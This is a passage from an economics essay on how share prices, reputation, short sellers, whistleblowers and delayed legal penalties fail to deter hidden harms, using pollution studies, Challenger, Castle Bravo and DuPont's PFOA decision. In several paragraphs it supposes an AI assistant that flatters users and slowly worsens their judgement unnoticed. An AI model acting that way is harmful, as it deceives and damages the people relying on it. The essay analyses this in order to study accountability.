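### Pollution costs about as much as the law demands

Pollution is a harder test because it can badly hurt many people. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly collected 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when that report was of an allegation and 1.58% when it was of formal charges, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of their 2005 paper by the investment firm Mirova.

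Investors clearly react to pollution, but they seem to react mainly to the legal and cleanup costs. The researchers found penalty figures for 148 of the cases. In 2000 dollars, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleaning up or complying with the law was $93.6 million. These costs averaged 2.26% of a firm's market value, while the average loss in share value was only 0.62%, so the share loss appears to include nothing for damaged reputation.

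Subtracting the whole clean-up cost from the fall in the share price could hide a real reputational loss, because contaminated sites are often known about for years and investors may already have expected much of the cost. The falls varied with the size of the eventual fine or damages but not with the cost of the clean-up, which fits this explanation. When Karpoff and his co-authors dropped the cases that the press first reported at settlement, they attributed about 20.5% of the loss to reputation, but they could not distinguish this estimate from zero. For fraud, the same summary puts reputation's share of the loss above 90%.

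A 2019 replication confirmed these results and extended them to more recent violations. Share prices fell less than before, and there was still no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had gone up in dollars but down relative to the firms' market values.

If firms that harm outsiders lose little beyond legal penalties, deterrence depends almost entirely on those penalties. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) found no significant relation between the penalty and the size of the firm, and they could explain very little of the variation in penalties. A penalty that doesn't grow with the firm takes a smaller percentage off the value of a large company. Managers also have trouble predicting the penalty, so they may not give it much weight when they decide how to dispose of waste.

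### Lost customers

Share prices reflect what investors expect customers to do, but there is less evidence of what customers actually did. In *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, Alexander (1999) studied public companies accused of federal crimes in the United States and often found reports that customers had ended or suspended their dealings with the firm, or that managers or employees had left. These reports were more common when the victims were customers, as in fraud, than when they were third parties, as in environmental crime.

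Reports of customers leaving were also more common when the share price had dropped significantly at the first news of the crime. This supports the view that the drop was a forecast of lost business, although a report that some customers have left gives little information about how much they used to buy.

CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014), which summarizes research on 2,645 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2009, describes lasting losses of sales at fraudulent firms, along with higher selling and administrative costs. Investors brought these lawsuits, so customers seem to react even when the firm has deceived someone else who trades with it, perhaps because they wonder whether they will be next or whether the firm will survive. The share prices of the firms' large customers also fell, so a customer can suffer before it has time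 to find another supplier.

### Backlash on behalf of others

Customers and employees care about more than themselves. Some people refuse to buy petrol from a company after an oil spill that did not harm them. Alexander and Arlen accept that an infamous environmental crime can drive customers away for this reason, but they think that most customers do not respond and that the effect fades.

It may be so limited because people separate their judgement of a company's morals from their judgement of its performance, which psychologists call moral decoupling. Someone can think that a clothing brand treats workers disgracefully but makes good jackets, and so feel able to buy one. Orth, Hoffmann and Brunk (2017) examined moral decoupling in *Consumer Response to Unethical Corporate Behavior*, and their results generally supported an earlier study of how people excuse public figures.

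The best evidence against a strict rule comes from *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines data breaches and about 2,700 other events that damaged companies' reputations, as recorded by the data provider RepRisk. Share prices fell by 1 to 1.5% around both kinds of event, and affected firms had lower market values relative to their book values for up to five years. More customers left after the RepRisk events. Surveys showed weaker brands after data breaches, even though a breach can leave the product unchanged, as in the paper's example of a leak of employee records at Coca-Cola.

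These results show that customers can turn against a firm over something other than the quality of its product. They are less informative about harm to third parties, because a data breach usually hurts the firm's own customers or employees, and the RepRisk events mix problems with products, social misconduct and breaches of regulations. If defective products drove away most of the customers who left, the results would fit the ordinary rule.

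To repair the damage after a RepRisk event, the firms gave about $1 million to $1.9 million more to charity each year than unaffected firms did, a small amount for a large company. After data breaches, they raised annual pay by $600 to $1,200 per employee, but only when the breach had exposed employees' records. They were apparently trying to placate the people who had been hurt and could leave.

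The same distinction applies to labour scandals. A company that endangers its own staff may have to pay more to recruit and keep them. But injured workers who sew shirts for a subcontractor abroad are third parties to the brand that sells the shirts, so they have to rely on the sympathy of its customers or on the law.

Some harms affect both customers and outsiders. Volkswagen's software deceived the people who bought its cars, and it exposed people who had never owned a Volkswagen to more pollution. The distinction between customers and outsiders helps explain why Volkswagen's shares fell so far, but not why General Motors' shares fell so little, since many of the people who died were in its cars.

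The rule therefore holds reasonably well on average, but not in every case. A firm can lose customers over harm to outsiders if the harm is notorious enough or makes people doubt the product. Falsified pollution records, for instance, might lead a buyer to wonder whether the firm falsified its safety tests too. Lenders may also charge more if they expect repeated fines. But the evidence on pollution doesn't suggest that these effects usually add much to the legal penalty.

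### Customers who cannot tell

Nearly all of this research concerns customers who knew, or soon learned, that a firm had wronged them. Klein and Leffler assume that if a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next purchase. They note that the temptation to cheat grows if buyers communicate poorly or forget, or if new, uninformed buyers keep arriving. Rogerson (1981) analysed markets in which buyers may misjudge a product even after using it. MacLeod reviewed how people enforce incomplete contracts and concluded that the efficiency of the repeat-purchase mechanism depends heavily on the kind of good or service.

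A small change to the earlier model shows how much this matters. Suppose customers take $T$ years to notice that they have been cheated, and that until then cheating adds $g$ a year to the honest profit $\pi_h$. Honesty now pays only if

$$\frac{g}{\pi_h} < \frac{1}{(1+r)^T - 1}$$

At a discount rate of 8% a year, if customers notice cheating after one year, the firm stays honest unless cheating would add more than 12.5 times the honest profit. That threshold falls to 46% of the honest profit if customers take 15 years to notice, and to 11% if they take 30. Customers who never notice have no reason to leave, so they are no more of a threat to the firm than the people downwind of its factory.

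An AI assistant that slowly worsens its users' judgement would have customers like these. A woman who follows its advice and falls out with her sister can't see how the quarrel would have gone with better advice. She has no reason to leave until somebody compares the lives of many users with those of similar people who used a different assistant or none, preferably by assigning people to the groups at random. The comparison also has to show that her assistant is worse than others. If it shows only that all assistants flatter their users, she has no better one to switch to, like a cartel's customer, and can only stay or do without an assistant altogether.

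The customer also has to hear about the result and believe it, which may be hard if flattery has won her trust, as it did with participants in experiments by Cheng and her colleagues.

An employer that buys an assistant for 5,000 staff can give different departments different products, count the mistakes and cancel a contract. Business customers are therefore more likely to notice a problem, but only if it affects the work. The developer is best placed to run the comparison because it decides which version each user gets and can follow what happens next, but it can also keep an unwelcome result to itself.

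## Whether prices fall before a secret harm comes out

An unwelcome result may affect a firm's share price even if the firm hides it. Employees can sell their shares, short sellers can investigate, and journalists can obtain a memo. Fama never expected prices to reflect all private information, but in two famous cases traders seem to have worked out a secret well before the public had an official answer.

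### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, soon after take-off. Four listed companies were the main contractors. Rockwell International built the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank and Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets. More than four months later, a presidential commission concluded that the O-ring seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters had lost their resilience in the cold.

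*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examined how the four companies' shares traded on the day of the explosion.

| Company | Share of sales from NASA | Return on the day | Usual daily standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | 18.2% | −11.86% | 1.86% |
| Martin Marietta | 11.0% | −3.25% | 1.79% |
| Rockwell | 11.9% | −2.48% | 1.79% |
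| Lockheed | 8.5% | −2.14% | 1.36% |

Thirteen minutes after the explosion, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol because sell orders far exceeded buy orders. The other three firms' shares kept trading, fell by 5 to 9% within half an hour, and then recovered much of the loss. Morton Thiokol reopened about 6% down and kept falling. The next morning's *New York Times* still treated the cause as an open question and reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta made.

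Morton Thiokol depended on NASA more than the others did, so a long delay to the shuttle programme would have hurt it more. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. They also compare the $200 million that shareholders lost that day with what the disaster later cost the company. Legal settlements, a payment to NASA, repair work done at no profit and a contract it no longer bid for come to about $207 million. That is close to the $200 million, but $150 million of it is a guess at the profit on a contract that Morton Thiokol might not have won. Analysts at several brokers thought at the time that the shares had fallen too far.

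Nobody knows how traders identified the right company. Some of Morton Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching that morning, so they could have guessed the cause at once. Maloney and Mulherin found no sales that day by the senior insiders who have to report their trades, but engineers and junior managers don't have to report theirs. Whoever sold before the halt avoided losses of only about $114,000 in total. Anyone who bought the other three companies' shares as they fell and sold them at the close would have made about $24,000, a return of 0.5% on a day when the Dow Jones index rose 1.1%. The halt may also have been a clue to traders on the exchange floor.

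Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues (1996) also concluded in *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* that investors identified Morton Thiokol within days. This is still only one case with four main suspects, so a random guess would have had a one in four chance of being right.

The share price before the explosion is more relevant to hidden harms. NASA had worried about the seals since at least 1982, one of its analysts warned about them in July 1985, and that October Morton Thiokol asked a conference of automotive engineers for help with them. None of this had a visible effect on the share price. Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading, price changes or short selling on the days of earlier launches, and the shares were slightly up on the morning of the disaster.

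The price before the disaster may still have been right. The $200 million loss was 12% of the company's market value, so the company was worth about $1.7 billion. If informed traders had put the chance of disaster on a particular launch at 5%, they would have valued the company $10 million, or 0.6%, lower. The share price routinely moved three times that much in a day. Even a trader who knew all about the O-rings would have had little reason to bet against the company, and if many had done so, the effect would have been too small for a researcher to detect.

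### The fuel in the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the American military. He and his colleagues knew the government was developing a new hydrogen bomb and wondered what was in it, but the physicists wouldn't tell him. He had a short list of metals, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, so he looked up their producers in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices. Only Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply. Alchian circulated a memo naming lithium, and within days the head of RAND told him to withdraw the memo, which no longer exists.

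Newhard (2014) reconstructed the study in *The stock market speaks*. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first bomb with solid lithium fuel, which exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected six. Lithium Corporation's share price rose 73% in the two months before the test. It rose another 28% in March, while a thorium producer's rose 20% and a beryllium producer's fell 5%. Over all of 1954 it gained 461%, while the other three metal companies in the study gained between 61% and 64%.

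The story has some weak points, several of which appear in Newhard's own records. Lithium's role was not completely secret. *Popular Science* had speculated about it in 1952, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called the metal key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named its three producers. The shares had jumped 34% in November, before that article, but the company was also doing good business with ordinary customers who used lithium in grease and ceramics. It reported profits of $113,071 for the first nine months of 1953, up from $16,446 a year earlier. Alchian recalled the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, but they ended 1953 at just over $5 and did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test.

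Some secret knowledge may well have affected the share price, but people who read the newspapers closely could also have bought the shares. The secret was also good news for a small company that depended heavily on one metal. Bad news is harder to trade on, because anyone with money can buy shares, but selling them requires owning or borrowing them first.

In both cases, people knew what question to ask and had only a few possible answers. Traders looked for the company at fault after a public explosion, and Alchian looked for a metal because he knew a bomb existed. When a user's judgement slowly gets worse, no similar event prompts investors to look for a cause.

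### From private knowledge to a price

Private knowledge affects a stock's price when someone trades on it or tells other people who do. Suppose an engineer who knows of a defect sells her shares. The dealer who buys them sees more sellers than buyers and offers less for the next share. Other traders notice the fall, wonder what the seller knew, and may sell as well. The price can therefore fall without anyone making the defect public.

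Insiders had more freedom to trade on what they knew in Alchian's day. Newhard points out that Castle Bravo took place more than a decade before American courts ruled against insider trading in the Texas Gulf Sulphur case, and that the major legislation came only in the 1980s. These rules protect other investors from unfair losses, but they also discourage the people who know most from making trades that would move the price. Outsiders can still study the trades that senior managers report. But managers sell for many ordinary reasons, such as buying a house, so a sale is a weak sign of hidden trouble.

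Short sellers can lawfully trade on what they learn from their own research. In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, Karpoff and Lou (2010) examined whether short sellers detect false accounts before the public does. Karpoff and Lou measured abnormal short interest, which is the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back, minus the number expected for such a firm. Abnormal short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and it rose more when the misconduct was severe.

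Karpoff and Lou also found that short selling held down the inflated price while the accounts were false, and that frauds with more short selling came to light sooner. Short sellers may have helped expose the frauds, or frauds that are easy to detect may attract short sellers and get caught quickly anyway. Prices still didn't reflect all of the bad news. In the accounting cases that Karpoff studied with Lee and Martin, shares fell by an average of 25% on the day of the first public hint.

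Short sellers can also check for false accounts, because the firm publishes figures every quarter and an outsider can compare its reported sales with its cash or with its competitors' results. In *What Do Short Sellers Know?*, Boehmer, Jones and colleagues found that days with earnings or analyst news made up 12% of the days in their sample but accounted for over 24% of the underperformance of heavily shorted shares. Most of the underperformance still came on other days, so short sellers don't need a scheduled announcement to profit, but it helps. A harm that damages users without damaging earnings may produce no such announcement for many years.

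### Who uncovers fraud

Short sellers are only one of several groups that expose fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 64 cases the company itself did, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 cases divide as follows.

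| Who uncovered the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The figure for short sellers is based on a lenient test. They seldom reveal themselves, so Dyck and his co-authors credited them with any case in which short interest had risen far above its usual level in the three months before the news. Weighting the cases by the size of fines and settlements raised the journalists' share to 24%, probably because exposing a large scandal helps a journalist's career more.

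The study also tracked share prices for the fifteen days before and after each revelation. Prices fell by about 20% in the two days around the news, with few abnormal falls in the days before it. Most of the fall therefore came when the public found out, even if short sellers and insiders already knew something.

Employees often discover a fraud in the course of their work, while a short seller has to search through accounts and industry figures without knowing whether there is anything to find. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information makes a potential detector 15 percentage points more likely to uncover a fraud. This advantage disappeared when they gave larger frauds more weight, perhaps because a very large fraud justifies an expensive search.

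Employees who expose a fraud can face retaliation. Of those whose names became public, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud someone else exposed.

Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Americans who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers, and the successful claimants in this sample collected an average of $46.7 million. These rewards are more often available in healthcare, because the government pays for much of American healthcare. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries.

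### The frauds nobody catches

All 216 frauds came out. To estimate how many frauds never do, the same three researchers used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and about a fifth of large American companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for similar frauds.

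This worked as a natural experiment, in which outside events separate firms into groups much as a researcher would. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, looked only at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so that the new scrutiny could expose them but could not have deterred them. They assumed that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. Call this common rate $F$, the normal chance of detection $d$, and the chance of detection under the extra scrutiny $d_A$. Then

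$$\frac{\text{rate of exposed fraud, other firms}}{\text{rate of exposed fraud, Andersen clients}} = \frac{F \times d}{F \times d_A} = \frac{d}{d_A} \ge d$$

Since $d_A$ cannot exceed 1, $d$ can be no higher than the ratio. For example, if old frauds came to light at 30 in every thousand Andersen clients and 10 per thousand other firms, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds.

The researchers' best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It implies that about 10% of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in an average year. The estimate varies with the definition of fraud. It was 29% for frauds that auditors detected and 47% for securities fraud in general.

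That wider category is closer to a hidden harm. About a third of the securities frauds in the researchers' earlier sample were failures to tell investors about some other offence. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, had fixed prices with its rival Christie's, and shareholders sued because it had not disclosed how much of its revenue depended on price-fixing.

The assumption about Andersen's clients is open to challenge. The 2023 paper cites studies that found Andersen's audits no worse than those of other firms, but the three researchers' paper on whistleblowers cites evidence that its work had deteriorated before Enron. If Andersen's clients were already committing more fraud, the ratio is too low and normal scrutiny may catch more than a third. The estimate has also changed. A draft from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), also called *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, put detection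 at a quarter and the share of fraudulent companies at one in seven.

A one-third chance of detection lies between the 3.5% and 40% estimates cited earlier for accounting fraud. If a firm loses 38% of its value on average when detected, its expected loss is about 13% before any discount for delay. Slow harms are probably detected less often than fraud, because fraud is illegal and leaves records that somebody can check.

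### Why a correct short seller may lose money

Grossman and Stiglitz explained that prices can't reflect all the information that costs money to gather, because if they did, nobody would pay to gather it. Evidence on fraud shows that an employee may learn of a harm for free but can't legally trade on it, while a short seller can trade but must pay for the research.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described a further obstacle in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). The professionals who do arbitrage, which means trading to profit from a mispricing, mostly use other people's money. Suppose a fund has $100 of its clients' money and shorts shares that sell for $100 in total but are really worth $75. The harmful product sells well, the shares rise to $140, and the fund loses $40. Its clients can't easily judge its research, so many withdraw their money, and the lender of the shares demands more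 security. The fund has to buy the shares back at $140, which pushes the price up further. It was right about what the shares were worth, and the potential profit from shorting them is now much larger than at the start, but it no longer has the money to keep the position.

Holding a short position costs money even if the price never rises. In the earlier example, a firm is worth 1,000 if its product is harmless but has a 30% chance of losing everything in 15 years. If other investors ignore the danger until then, someone who shorts 1,000 worth of its shares can expect to gain 300 in 15 years, which is worth about 95 today at a discount rate of 8%. If interest on the sale proceeds covers the dividends owed to the lender of the shares, the remaining cost is the lender's fee. At 2% a year, the fee comes to 20 a year, which has a present value of 171. The trade therefore loses 76 on average,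 even though the short seller is right about the odds. Any fee above about 1.1% a year would make it unprofitable.

A short seller can shorten the wait by making its case public. In May 2002 the hedge fund manager David Einhorn told an investment conference that he had bet against Allied Capital because he thought its accounts were questionable. The shares fell by more than 10% the next day, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later investigated. *Short campaigns by hedge funds* (2026) found abnormal returns of −7% associated with such campaigns and no evidence that the funds' public statements were manipulative. It also describes the risks, such as the threats of violence that short sellers of the video-game retailer GameStop faced in 2021.

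These campaigns depend on persuading other investors quickly. Suspicious financial accounts may be enough to do that, but a forecast that some users will be worse off in 2040 probably isn't.

### Harms that only the firm's data can show

According to Maloney and Mulherin, the presidential commission on the Challenger explosion wrote that careful analysis of earlier flights would have revealed that the O-ring seals suffered more damage in the cold. People at NASA and its contractor could have found this pattern in their own records. Investors reacted only after the explosion.

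Suppose instead that an AI developer's usage records contain signs that its assistant is slowly making people worse at managing their money. Auditors will probably not find them, because they check the accounts, which are accurate. Analysts who follow earnings will see a successful product. A short seller can use the assistant, which is easier than getting inside a chemical plant, and could pay for an experiment like the one by Cheng and her colleagues. But such an experiment would show only the effect of a short conversation. To run a study lasting several years, the short seller would have to pay to borrow the shares throughout or delay the short sale until the study was finished.

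Industry regulators have a better chance of finding a hidden harm if the law lets them demand the firm's records. Dyck and colleagues found that some regulators uncovered securities fraud while using their powers for other purposes. But a regulator still has to know which comparison to ask for, and the firm may never have made it. DuPont controlled the evidence about its own chemical, which shows how much a firm's choices can affect what regulators find.

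Employees are the most likely source of early information about a hidden harm, since some of them work with the data every day. But a data scientist who sees a worrying trend has weaker evidence than an accountant who finds a forged invoice, because colleagues can always suggest another explanation for the trend. The rewards that seem to encourage whistleblowers in healthcare are for reporting fraud against the government, so harm to users alone would not qualify. The data scientist also can't legally sell shares based on what she knows if it is important enough to move the price. If she gives the company's records to a journalist instead, most investors will learn of the harm when the story appears, and the price will probably fall then.

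## How delay shrinks the penalty

Even if a journalist eventually publishes a firm's records, the firm may not pay until decades after its managers decided to continue the harm. DuPont is the best-documented example. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales used thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits against the company to work out what its managers knew about the toxic chemical PFOA and what it would have cost to stop releasing it.

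### The decision in 1984

DuPont used PFOA from 1951 to 2013 to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. The chemical does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood.

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and in 1979 the company's laboratory reported that the chemical killed dogs. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont about eye defects in rat fetuses whose mothers had received PFOA. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Seven babies are too few to prove anything, but the rate was above the 20% that DuPont considered alarming under its own guidelines. The company moved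 its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant, and some of the samples contained PFOA. That May, nine heads of business units met at headquarters with the chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn the waste in an incinerator, or carry on as before. An earlier draft by Shapira and Zingales (2017) also lists cutting production as an option. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using PFOA. They carried on as before, and DuPont more than doubled its production.

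Outsiders learned almost nothing about PFOA until the early 2000s. In 2012 an independent science panel linked it to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. About 3,500 of the 70,000 people who drank the contaminated water had one of these diseases, although some of them would have fallen ill anyway.

### What each option was worth

DuPont's managers estimated in 1984 that replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million in annual profit at risk. Shapira and Zingales assumed that this profit would grow with inflation until 2013 and discounted it at 17.1% a year, a rate that includes a risk premium. On these assumptions, using PFOA was worth about $1.1 billion in 1984.

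According to the memo on the meeting, the incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in present value. The harm to health was far greater, at least $369 million. This figure covers only the extra cases of the six diseases among the 70,000 neighbours and leaves out pain, other illnesses and damage to the environment.

DuPont's penalty depended on what it eventually had to pay. Shapira and Zingales discounted the payments at 9.8%, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984. The last column shows each payment discounted at that rate.

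| Year | Payment | Amount, $ million | Value in 1984, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2005 | Lawsuit over drinking water | 107 | 15.0 |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | 350 | 49.1 |
| 2005 | Settlement with the EPA | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| 2017 | Settlement of 3,500 injury claims | 670 | 30.6 |
| Total | | 1,143.7 | 97.1 |

They round the total to $100 million and describe a $1 billion sanction in 2017 as equivalent to $100 million in 1984. Taken literally, this implies a discount rate of about 7%, since $1.072^{33}$ is roughly 10. At 9.8%, a single payment of $1 billion in 2017 would have been worth $46 million in 1984. Their total is about twice that because DuPont paid some of the money in 2005, and those earlier payments make up two-thirds of the present value.

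Managers who cared only about shareholders would have bought the incinerator if it cost less than the expected penalty it removed. The break-even chance of punishment is therefore

$$q^* = \frac{\text{cost of the incinerator}}{\text{present value of the sanctions}} = \frac{18.8}{100} \approx 19\%$$

The next table compares the options in millions of 1984 dollars, assuming that the incinerator would have prevented all the harm and sanctions.

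| Option | Value to society | Value to DuPont if punishment is certain | Value to DuPont at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use it with an incinerator | 1,081 | 1,081 | 1,081 |
| Use it without one | 731 | 1,000 | 1,090 |

At a 10% chance of punishment, doing without the incinerator gained shareholders about $9 million and cost society $350 million. These sanctions also could not have persuaded DuPont to give up PFOA, because even if its managers had been certain of paying every dollar on the dates in the table, continuing to use it would still have been worth $1 billion to them.

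### Ten or twenty years sooner

If every payment had come 10 or 20 years earlier, with the amounts unchanged, a much lower chance of punishment would have been enough to change the decision.

| Timing of the payments | Value in 1984, $ million | Break-even chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 100 | 19% |
| 10 years earlier | 255 | 7.4% |
| 20 years earlier | 650 | 2.9% |

Shapira and Zingales report $746 million and 2.5% for the last case, but applying their 9.8% rate gives the figures used here. The pattern is similar for a single $1 billion payment discounted at 7.2%. The break-even chance is 19% if the payment comes after 33 years, 7.6% after 20 years and 3.8% after 10.

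Larger sanctions make little difference if they come late enough. DuPont and two companies that took over parts of its business, Chemours and Corteva, are still settling claims over PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that include PFOA. In August 2026 a federal judge approved New Jersey's settlements with the three companies and 3M, worth more than $2.5 billion (Reuters, *New Jersey's $2.5 billion 'forever chemicals' settlements with DuPont, 3M, others*, 2026). Chemours also agreed to pay $450 million in what CBS News called the first federal settlement over PFAS. In September the three companies settled with North Carolina for $455 million (Claims Journal, *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M*, 2026).

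Together that is about $3.4 billion. Much of it concerns other sites and chemicals, and some of it is 3M's. But even if DuPont had paid all of it in 2026 because of the 1984 decision, the payment would have added only $67 million to the expected sanctions in 1984 dollars and lowered the break-even chance from 19% to 11%.

Delay can also reduce a penalty after the parties have settled. Chemours, DuPont and Corteva agreed to pay New Jersey $875 million over 25 years, according to Indian Chemical News' *Chemours, DuPont and Corteva agree to resolve all environmental claims including PFAS* (2025). DuPont (2025) put the present value of those payments at about $500 million before tax.

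Courts could cancel the effect of delay by charging interest from the date of the harm. If the interest compounds at the same rate that managers use for discounting, a loss of $L$ grows to $L(1+r)^t$ by the time the firm pays, and discounting brings it back to $L$. Shapira and Zingales recommend a move toward this approach. Most American courts that award such interest do not compound it, and many states cap the rate. Interest also doesn't penalize a firm for harms that nobody traces to it.

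### Why nothing stopped it

A company that pollutes normally has to fear lawsuits, regulators and the loss of its reputation. If one of these is weak, another may make up for it. All three failed with PFOA, mainly because they relied on information that DuPont controlled.

People can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. The case that exposed PFOA began with a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, found a passing reference to the chemical among tens of thousands of company documents. DuPont's managers had done much to prevent such a discovery. A company lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down, and when scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA's effects on health, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The largest settlement came about 16 years after the news began to come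 out.

Regulators also had little information about the risks. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed companies to keep using chemicals already on the market. The EPA could require tests of such a chemical only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and most of that evidence was in the companies' files. In 1991 the agency offered lighter treatment to companies that admitted to risks they had failed to report. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

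The managers' reputations hardly suffered. Shapira and Zingales searched news databases for the executives who had sent or received the internal documents, and found only the chief medical officer in coverage of PFOA. They also traced the 29 members of DuPont's 1984 board. By 2003, when serious press attention began, 19 of them had died or retired, and the press did not connect the other ten with PFOA.

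They conclude from this that reputation deters harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harms that are delayed, dispersed and uncertain. The claim is plausible, and it implies that reputation would not deter the harms of the flattering AI assistant. But DuPont's neighbours were also third parties, and pollution seems to do little damage to firms' reputations even when the news is recent, so one case can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of who was hurt.

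### How much one case can show

Shapira and Zingales do not claim that most companies behave like this. They picked DuPont partly because it had an excellent reputation and seemed an unlikely offender. Their evidence comes from a harm that became public. They rely heavily on documents that the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained and on Bilott's book. They found no sign that DuPont's directors or chief executives took part in the decision.

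The documents also contain no calculation of the chance of punishment, so nobody knows whether the executives thought it was below 19%. Shapira and Zingales argue that they must have thought so, because DuPont paid so much only after four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the farmers' case, managers wrote careless emails, a West Virginia court had just allowed healthy people to claim the cost of medical monitoring, and the lawyers spent settlement money on a huge health study. If the events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

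This argument is weaker than it looks. Any one route to exposure seems unlikely in hindsight, but there may have been many others. Bilott learned of PFOA because 3M announced that it would stop making the chemical, after a 3M employee had reported concerns to the regulator. Some of the four events also affected the size of the sanctions more than the chance of any sanction. A manager in 1984 might reasonably have expected a fairly high chance of a much smaller penalty, which could still have made the incinerator a poor investment.

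It is also unclear how large a penalty the executives expected. Shapira and Zingales note that insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but date this to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term, low-level exposure was not a health hazard, though the memo left out important evidence.

Some changes to the assumptions would strengthen their conclusion. PFOA had been leaking for 33 years by 1984, and an incinerator could not have removed what was already in the ground. If the incinerator had prevented only half of the sanctions, the break-even chance would double from 19% to 38%. Using the ten-year interest rate of the time, 13.5%, for both the incinerator and the sanctions would instead raise the 19% to about 27%. Including a reputational penalty, which the 19% figure leaves out, would weaken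 the conclusion. If that penalty had been as large as the legal one, the break-even chance would have been half as high.

### How far ahead investors look

The DuPont calculation assumes that shareholders discount every future dollar at the usual rate, however distant. If investors give little thought to the distant future, a late loss will lower the share price by even less than discounting alone would.

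Testing whether investors look far ahead requires events that could be foreseen many years in advance, such as the changes in demand that follow a rise in births. If unusually many children are born this year, more families will need bicycles in a few years, and many years later more people will buy life insurance. Investors who look far enough ahead should bid up the shares of bicycle makers and life insurers as soon as the birth figures come out.

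DellaVigna and Pollet (2007), in *Demographics and Industry Returns*, examined whether investors account for predictable changes in demand, using 48 American industries between 1939 and 2003. They forecast the size of each age group from births, deaths and migration, then combined this with household surveys of how much people of different ages spent on each product to forecast demand for each industry. The forecasts used only information available at the time. When forecast demand growth was one percentage point a year higher, the companies' average return on equity was 13.8% rather than 11.1%.

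DellaVigna and Pollet then tested whether the forecasts predicted share returns over the following year:

$$AR_{t+1} = \gamma + \delta_0\, g_{0-5} + \delta_1\, g_{5-10} + \varepsilon$$

Here $AR_{t+1}$ is an industry's abnormal return in the coming year, $g_{0-5}$ is its forecast yearly demand growth over the next five years, and $g_{5-10}$ is the growth forecast for the five years after that. If investors look more than ten years ahead, both coefficients should be zero, because prices already reflect the forecasts. If they look between five and ten years ahead, $\delta_1$ should be positive, because during the year they begin to see some of the later growth and bid prices up.

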